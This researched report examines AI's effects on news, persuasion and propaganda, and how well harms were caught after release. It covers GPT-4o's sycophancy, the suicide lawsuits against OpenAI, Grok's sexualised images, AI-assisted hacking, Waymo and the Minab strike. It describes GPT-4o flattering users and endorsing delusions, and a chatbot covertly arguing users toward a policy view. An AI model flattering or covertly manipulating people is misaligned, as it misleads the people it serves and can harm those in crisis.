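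Accurate AI summaries could do harm too, by keeping readers away from the people who gather the news. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Some of the difference may arise because simple questions are more likely to produce a summary and less likely to need a click. The Financial Times has reported a fall of 25 to 30 percent in readers arriving from search engines. If publishers lose enough income this way, they will employ fewer reporters, and AI systems will have fewer reliable articles to summarise. Each step is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how much reporting has disappeared because of AI.

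### Why persuasive models are less accurate

Some critics worry more about AI that changes people's minds than about unintended errors. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can do this in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. Across 19 models and 707 issues, the average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group.

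Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point to the model's persuasive effect. Telling the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence did more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion also helped. The model made more checkable claims under the methods that worked best.

The checks rated 81 percent of those 466,769 claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. With the most persuasive combinations of methods, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

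When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, so lying itself doesn't seem to work better. The falsehoods more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a campaign that aimed only to persuade could end up spreading falsehoods that didn't help its cause.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half, while AI produced nearly 300 almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

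In the paper's latest version, AI also increased donations to charity by slightly more than three times as much as canvassers did, up from nearly three times in an earlier version. Out of a £1 bonus, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers increased it by about 7.

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the system. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

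### One point and twenty-one points

The persuasive effects fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, as had any effect on a new decision about giving to charity.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reported a still more reassuring result. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

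These results are compatible because people received much less argument when the chatbot hid its purpose than they did in an open debate. Fading can't explain the whole gap, since about 8 of the 21 points would be left after a month if they faded as fast as in the 2025 experiments. The secret arguments must also have been much weaker to begin with. People who mostly want help with recipes and spreadsheets seldom mention economic policy, and a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't make dozens of claims in ten minutes, whereas in an open debate the topic fills the whole conversation.

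The two figures therefore apply to different dangers. The 21 points show what a campaign could do if it got voters to argue with its chatbot, but Hackenburg and colleagues question in both papers how many people would do so without being paid. The 1 point is a better guide to what a company might achieve by secretly tilting an assistant that people use for other things. The effect on each person is small, but a company with a billion users would be moving all of them at once. Many elections are decided by less than one point, although a point on an opinion scale is not the same as a point of the vote. The experiment also covered only one policy for eight weeks, while people may use the same assistant for years.

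### Russian and Iranian campaigns

Governments have tried to use chatbots for propaganda. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian operation, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that were presented as leaks, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, but the operation's AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

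In both cases, AI supplied text, which propagandists had never lacked. The operators reached an audience through people and institutions that readers had some reason to trust, such as a research centre or a news site. The comments had no such help and mostly went unread. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that, in mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

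OpenAI's account covers only operations that the company caught on its own service, and a careful operator could run an open-weight model without any company watching. An official denial proves that a claim spread, but not that anyone believed it. Still, propagandists have had ChatGPT for four years, and the campaigns OpenAI describes look more like old methods with cheaper writing than like the mass automated persuasion that people feared when GPT-2 appeared.

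### The missing comparison group

None of these studies can answer the critics' larger question, which is what AI has done to public knowledge and trust as a whole. The answer would be a subtraction:

effect of AI = trust in the news today − trust in the news today if nobody had released AI

According to the University of Oxford, trust in the news has fallen to 37 percent, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, and it fell in 29 of 48 markets in the latest survey. Chatbot use rose in the same year, but trust might have fallen just as far without chatbots, and nobody can observe a 2026 without them for comparison.

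Researchers usually estimate a technology's effects by comparing people who use it with people who don't, but that would be misleading here because the two groups differed from the start. Among the people who follow the news most closely, 18 percent use chatbots for it, compared with 7 percent of those who look at the news once a day. If chatbot users turn out to be better informed, they may have been better informed before they started using chatbots.

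An experimenter can deal with that by choosing at random who gives up chatbots for a month, and the experiment would be well worth doing. But it would measure only what a person gains or loses by using a chatbot. Non-users still see AI summaries when they search, read articles that reporters wrote with AI, and live among voters who rely on it. If a local newspaper closes because its readers have moved to chatbots, both groups in the experiment lose it, so comparing them doesn't reveal the loss. Once nearly everyone has the system, researchers can find an unaffected comparison group only in data from before its release.

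### Whether a staggered release would have kept one

AI companies could have planned the kind of experiment that Facebook's college-by-college roll-out created by accident. Suppose a company had released its chatbot in half of a country's regions, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. If trust in the news fell during that year by 3 points in the first group and by 1 point in the second, the best estimate would be that the chatbot lowered trust by 2 points. Other events in the country would have affected both groups, so their effects would cancel out.

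This would have worked for some questions. Local newspapers' income, pupils' results and people's knowledge of their own council are all fairly local, and a year might be long enough to see them change. National politics would be much harder to study, because an article written with AI in one region can reach the others within minutes. People also get round restrictions. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT suspended there for about four weeks in 2023, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used tools for evading the block more during that time. One company's restraint would also have achieved little once its rivals had released chatbots everywhere.

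A staggered release would therefore have preserved an imperfect comparison group for perhaps a year or two. That is still much better than none, and the delay would have been short compared with the two decades spent arguing about social media. Somebody would also have had to measure trust and knowledge in every region beforehand.

Differences in timing still give researchers a few chances to measure AI's effects. By March 2026 Google had introduced AI Overviews in every market that the Reuters Institute surveys except France. Researchers could compare French publishers' traffic with that of publishers in neighbouring countries before and after the summaries arrived there. This could show roughly how much traffic the summaries take, although one country is a weak comparison group, since France differs from its neighbours in many other ways and people there can still use chatbots.

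### How far the record supports the critics

The charge of premature release is strongest on accuracy. Journalists found the faults in a few weeks with 30 ordinary questions, and a company could have hired them to do this before release. The argument for release in steps, that real use reveals faults testers would miss, therefore does not apply here. Developers can fairly reply that they knew chatbots made mistakes and warned their users. In that case they knew about the problem and decided that the public could live with it, and the high level of trust among people who use AI for news suggests that the warnings have had little effect.

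There is good evidence that AI persuasion and propaganda have done limited harm so far. AI can win an argument with almost anyone who agrees to have one, but the effects shrink within months. Covert persuasion barely worked, and the known propaganda campaigns depended on human helpers. This evidence covers only models as strong as those studied, used in the same ways.

Extending that verdict to trust, journalism or democracy as a whole would be a mistake, because nobody has shown that AI has damaged them. But nobody has been in a position to show it, so the lack of proof is very weak evidence that they are unharmed. Critics can fairly say that companies gave up the best chance of finding out.

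In the nine countries that Simon and his colleagues surveyed, 67 percent of people had not used an AI agent in the previous week, and only 14 percent had used one for a real task. A company that wants agents to choose and deliver people's news could therefore still introduce them one region at a time, with independent researchers measuring what people know before and after.

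## Whether harms were noticed and corrected after release

Introducing agents region by region might reveal their effects, but someone would still have to act on the results. Developers who release systems in steps say they will notice harms early and correct them. This section uses six cases, mostly from 2025 and 2026, to judge how well that has worked. For each case, it records when the system came into use, who noticed the harm and when, when anyone corrected it, and what could not be undone.

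### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's users an updated version of GPT-4o, then the default model. Users soon found that it praised almost anything they typed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

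OpenAI gave a fuller and unusually frank account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the model's reward for each answer combined several signals, such as whether the answer was correct and whether it was safe. OpenAI had added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement and weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the problem.

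The update did well in automated tests, and the few users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to the pre-launch checks. The company released the update because of the good results, despite its testers' unease.

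The model had learned to give answers people liked, and the trial could hardly have revealed this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers. A small first release helps only if the developer measures something other than what the model was just trained to produce.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the figures looked good. It planned an early trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done for this one. It also acknowledged that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

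OpenAI corrected this quickly and easily because it hosted the model and still had the old version. Nobody knows what people did on the model's advice before then.

### Users in crisis and the lawsuits over deaths

Families now suing OpenAI allege that the old version also had problems. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents sued that August, alleging that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, and that it validated his thoughts and gave him information about methods (Carrier Management, 2025). In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

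OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That does not settle the matter, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give a dangerous answer in the same conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, the kind of use the Raines describe.

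OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. It also reported how often two versions of GPT-5 met the company's standard in deliberately difficult test conversations. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, slightly fewer than the total in Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

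| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Earlier GPT-5 met the standard | October GPT-5 met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

These people were not necessarily harmed by ChatGPT. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with 800 million users will reach many people in crisis. The signs are also hard to detect. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms, which is most of the number in the table's first row. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find the real cases.

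The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the tests. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller gain, with 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers. They agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Better answers in a test also do not prove that fewer people came to harm.

The earlier GPT-5's 27 percent matters as much as the later model's 92 percent, because the earlier model was already ChatGPT's default. OpenAI had given hundreds of millions of people a model that failed nearly three-quarters of a test the company had not yet run. The company did not decide to add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models until October, almost three years after ChatGPT's public release.

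A California court coordinated twelve of the lawsuits in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and by December there were 33. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes one of the newest, brought by the family of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 aged 15. They allege that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. He died six months after OpenAI announced its improvements, so if the allegation is true, those improvements were not enough to protect him.

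The rulings so far are procedural and do not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to any death. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In August, a year after the Raines sued, the judge in the California cases was still approving the lawyers who would lead them (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). A central question in those cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families could win by proving that it was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

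Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI in October, after Florida filed one in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe while rushing releases with too little testing. OpenAI admits that it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, which gives the accusation some support, but one bad update does not prove that the company deceived anyone. Iowa's suit has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so a court may have to consider whether a developer is liable for what its models do before release.

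### Grok's sexualised images and the European ban

On 29 December 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, gave users of his social network X a way to alter pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Many used it to undress women in photos. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the complaints on 3 January. By then, a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards". By 5 January, outside researchers had analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) reported that 53 percent contained people in minimal clothing, mostly women, and that 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

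The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, later estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. The figure of 23,000 is therefore based on about 100 images in the sample, so its margin of error is roughly 20% either way. The New York Times (2026) estimated 1.8 million, counting only sexualised images of women.

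X first limited the feature to paying users, on 9 January, but they could still use it to undress people, as Futurism (2026) pointed out. On 14 January X restricted what the feature could do. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account on X would no longer let anyone alter pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The separate Grok app reportedly still did. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* adds that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even when X deletes a post, copies that people have saved remain.

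The first app for undressing women in photographs appeared in 2019, so this harm was known before release, and a tester who asked Grok for such an image would have found the problem in minutes. Grok is therefore a poor example of learning about harms from real use, though it does show how quickly a company can act under public pressure.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States soon opened investigations. The European Union also changed its law. The European Commission had proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act in November 2025, and legislators added a ban on undressing tools to it. They reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the Commission welcomed the agreement as coming only five months after the proposal. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next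 Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

X took 16 days from launch to restrict the feature, while the EU took 338 days to bring its ban into effect. But X could reverse its decision, which covered only one feature of one product. The ban covers every provider in the EU market, including obscure websites with no reputation to protect, as well as people who use AI systems to make such images. Under the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a provider may not put a system that can make such images on the market without adequate technical safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

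The ban's text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), applies to realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of sexually explicit activities. Many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis, which the ban might not cover.

Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had already warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The next ban might come sooner, because the Commission can add new technologies to those the AI Act treats as risky, according to a defender of the Act quoted by Euronews (2026).

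### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Investigators knew which company to ask for a correction to Grok, but hackers can choose among many models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

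Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has established how many. The timing matches the British account, though a report often arrives well after the break-in.

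A company can close a resold account when it finds one, but no one can recall an open-weight model that attackers have already copied, so the organisations under attack have to improve their own defences. The British agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, because they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier attacks but of the same kinds. Most organisations could therefore protect themselves by following long-standing advice from experts, such as installing updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

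They have had that advice for years, however, and cheaper attacks make it riskier to ignore. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs a criminal £1,000 and has a one in a hundred chance of bringing in £50,000. The criminal takes in £500 per attack on average, and so loses £500. If AI cuts the cost to £100, the same attack makes an average profit of £400, even though the firm's defences are no weaker. Firms that were once too small to be worth attacking can no longer rely on their size to protect them.

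Officials noticed the increase fairly quickly, within about two months, but that did not stop it. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Repairing a computer also does not retrieve personal data that thieves have already copied.

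### Waymo's gradual expansion

Driverless cars provide the best case for learning by steps. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded to other cities. It began taking the public on freeways only in November 2025. Few AI companies expand this slowly by choice, and Waymo had little alternative, since every new city requires cars, preparation and often a permit.

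Waymo also publishes its results. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is the company's own, but American regulators require it to report crashes, which gives outsiders a way to check. The record is less informative about deaths. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only three or four over 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

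A good average can also hide a particular weakness. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

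Because Waymo had added freeway driving separately, regulators were able to take it away while the cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Nearly all the conditions for releasing in steps were present: the failures were visible, everyone knew whose cars they were, and both the company and the state could stop them. A chatbot that gives bad advice in private meets few of these conditions.

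### The school strike in Minab

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. The current system, supplied by the software company Palantir, helps officers find and choose targets. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

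The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

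By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Until it does, outsiders can't tell what needs correcting. If the intelligence was old, the military needs better records. If warnings were ignored, it needs different procedures, and if officers relied too much on the system, they may need more time for each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers may have worked at once. An inquiry could find out how long anyone spent checking the school. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the person approving a target sees only the outdated record the software used.

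Amodei's answer shows a gap in the theory of releasing AI in steps. The theory assumes that developers can see what their systems do, but a developer can't learn from an accident if its customer keeps the details secret.

### What incident databases can measure

Individual cases can't show whether harm from AI is becoming more common. Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents that might. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, which Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* describes as a record and 56 percent more than in 2023. But the database draws largely on news reports, so what it counts is closer to

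recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that anyone notices × share of those that get reported

If the number of actual incidents stays the same and the share the press reports rises from 10 to 15 percent, the count rises by half. AI use was also growing quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, so incidents per user may have fallen even as the total rose.

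Counting incidents can also hide differences in their size, since a database may give one entry to Grok's millions of images and another to a single wrongful arrest. Summaries can introduce errors too. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, but the Center estimated the number of sexualised images, and a picture alone rarely shows whether anyone consented.

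Incident databases capture sudden, shocking events better than slow harms. A pupil who never learns to write because a chatbot does it is unlikely to appear in the news. Harms that nobody traces to AI are also missing. The six cases here have the same bias, because each became known. The databases are useful for finding kinds of failure that testers should look for. To measure a trend, researchers need both the number of failures and the amount of use, which Waymo publishes but most AI companies do not.

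### How quickly each harm was corrected

| Case | In use from | Who noticed, and when | Correction | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI, within three days | Withdrawn from 28 April | Anything people did on its advice |
| ChatGPT and users in crisis | November 2022 | Families, in lawsuits from August 2025; OpenAI published figures that October | Partial, from 2025 | The deaths, though the cause is disputed |
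| Grok's image editing | 29 December 2025 | Users and the press, by 3 January 2026 | Restricted on X on 14 January; EU ban from 2 December | The abuse, and the saved copies |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | No single date | Security agencies, in autumn 2026 | None complete; depends on the defenders | The theft of private data |
| Waymo on freeways | November 2025 | California, by 11 November 2026 | Barred that day, then paused nationwide | No injuries, by Waymo's account |
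| Maven and the Minab strike | Project began in 2017 | The press, in 2026 | None published by 26 November 2026 | About 120 children's deaths |

Companies and regulators corrected harms quickly when the fault was easy to see and somebody could switch it off. The seriousness of the harm mattered much less. OpenAI withdrew a flattering model within days, but almost nine months after the deaths of about 120 children, nobody had published a correction. X acted within weeks of the pictures becoming public, but its first measure let paying users continue.

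Harm in private conversations took longer to notice, because a teenager having a dangerous exchange with a chatbot looks to others like someone doing homework. The companies hold the records that would reveal the harm, so earlier detection depends on whether they check them. Officials noticed cyberattacks fairly soon, but no company or government could withdraw the open models that attackers were using.

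Even a quick correction comes too late for the first people harmed, and on a service as large as ChatGPT, a rare fault can harm many people before the company corrects it.
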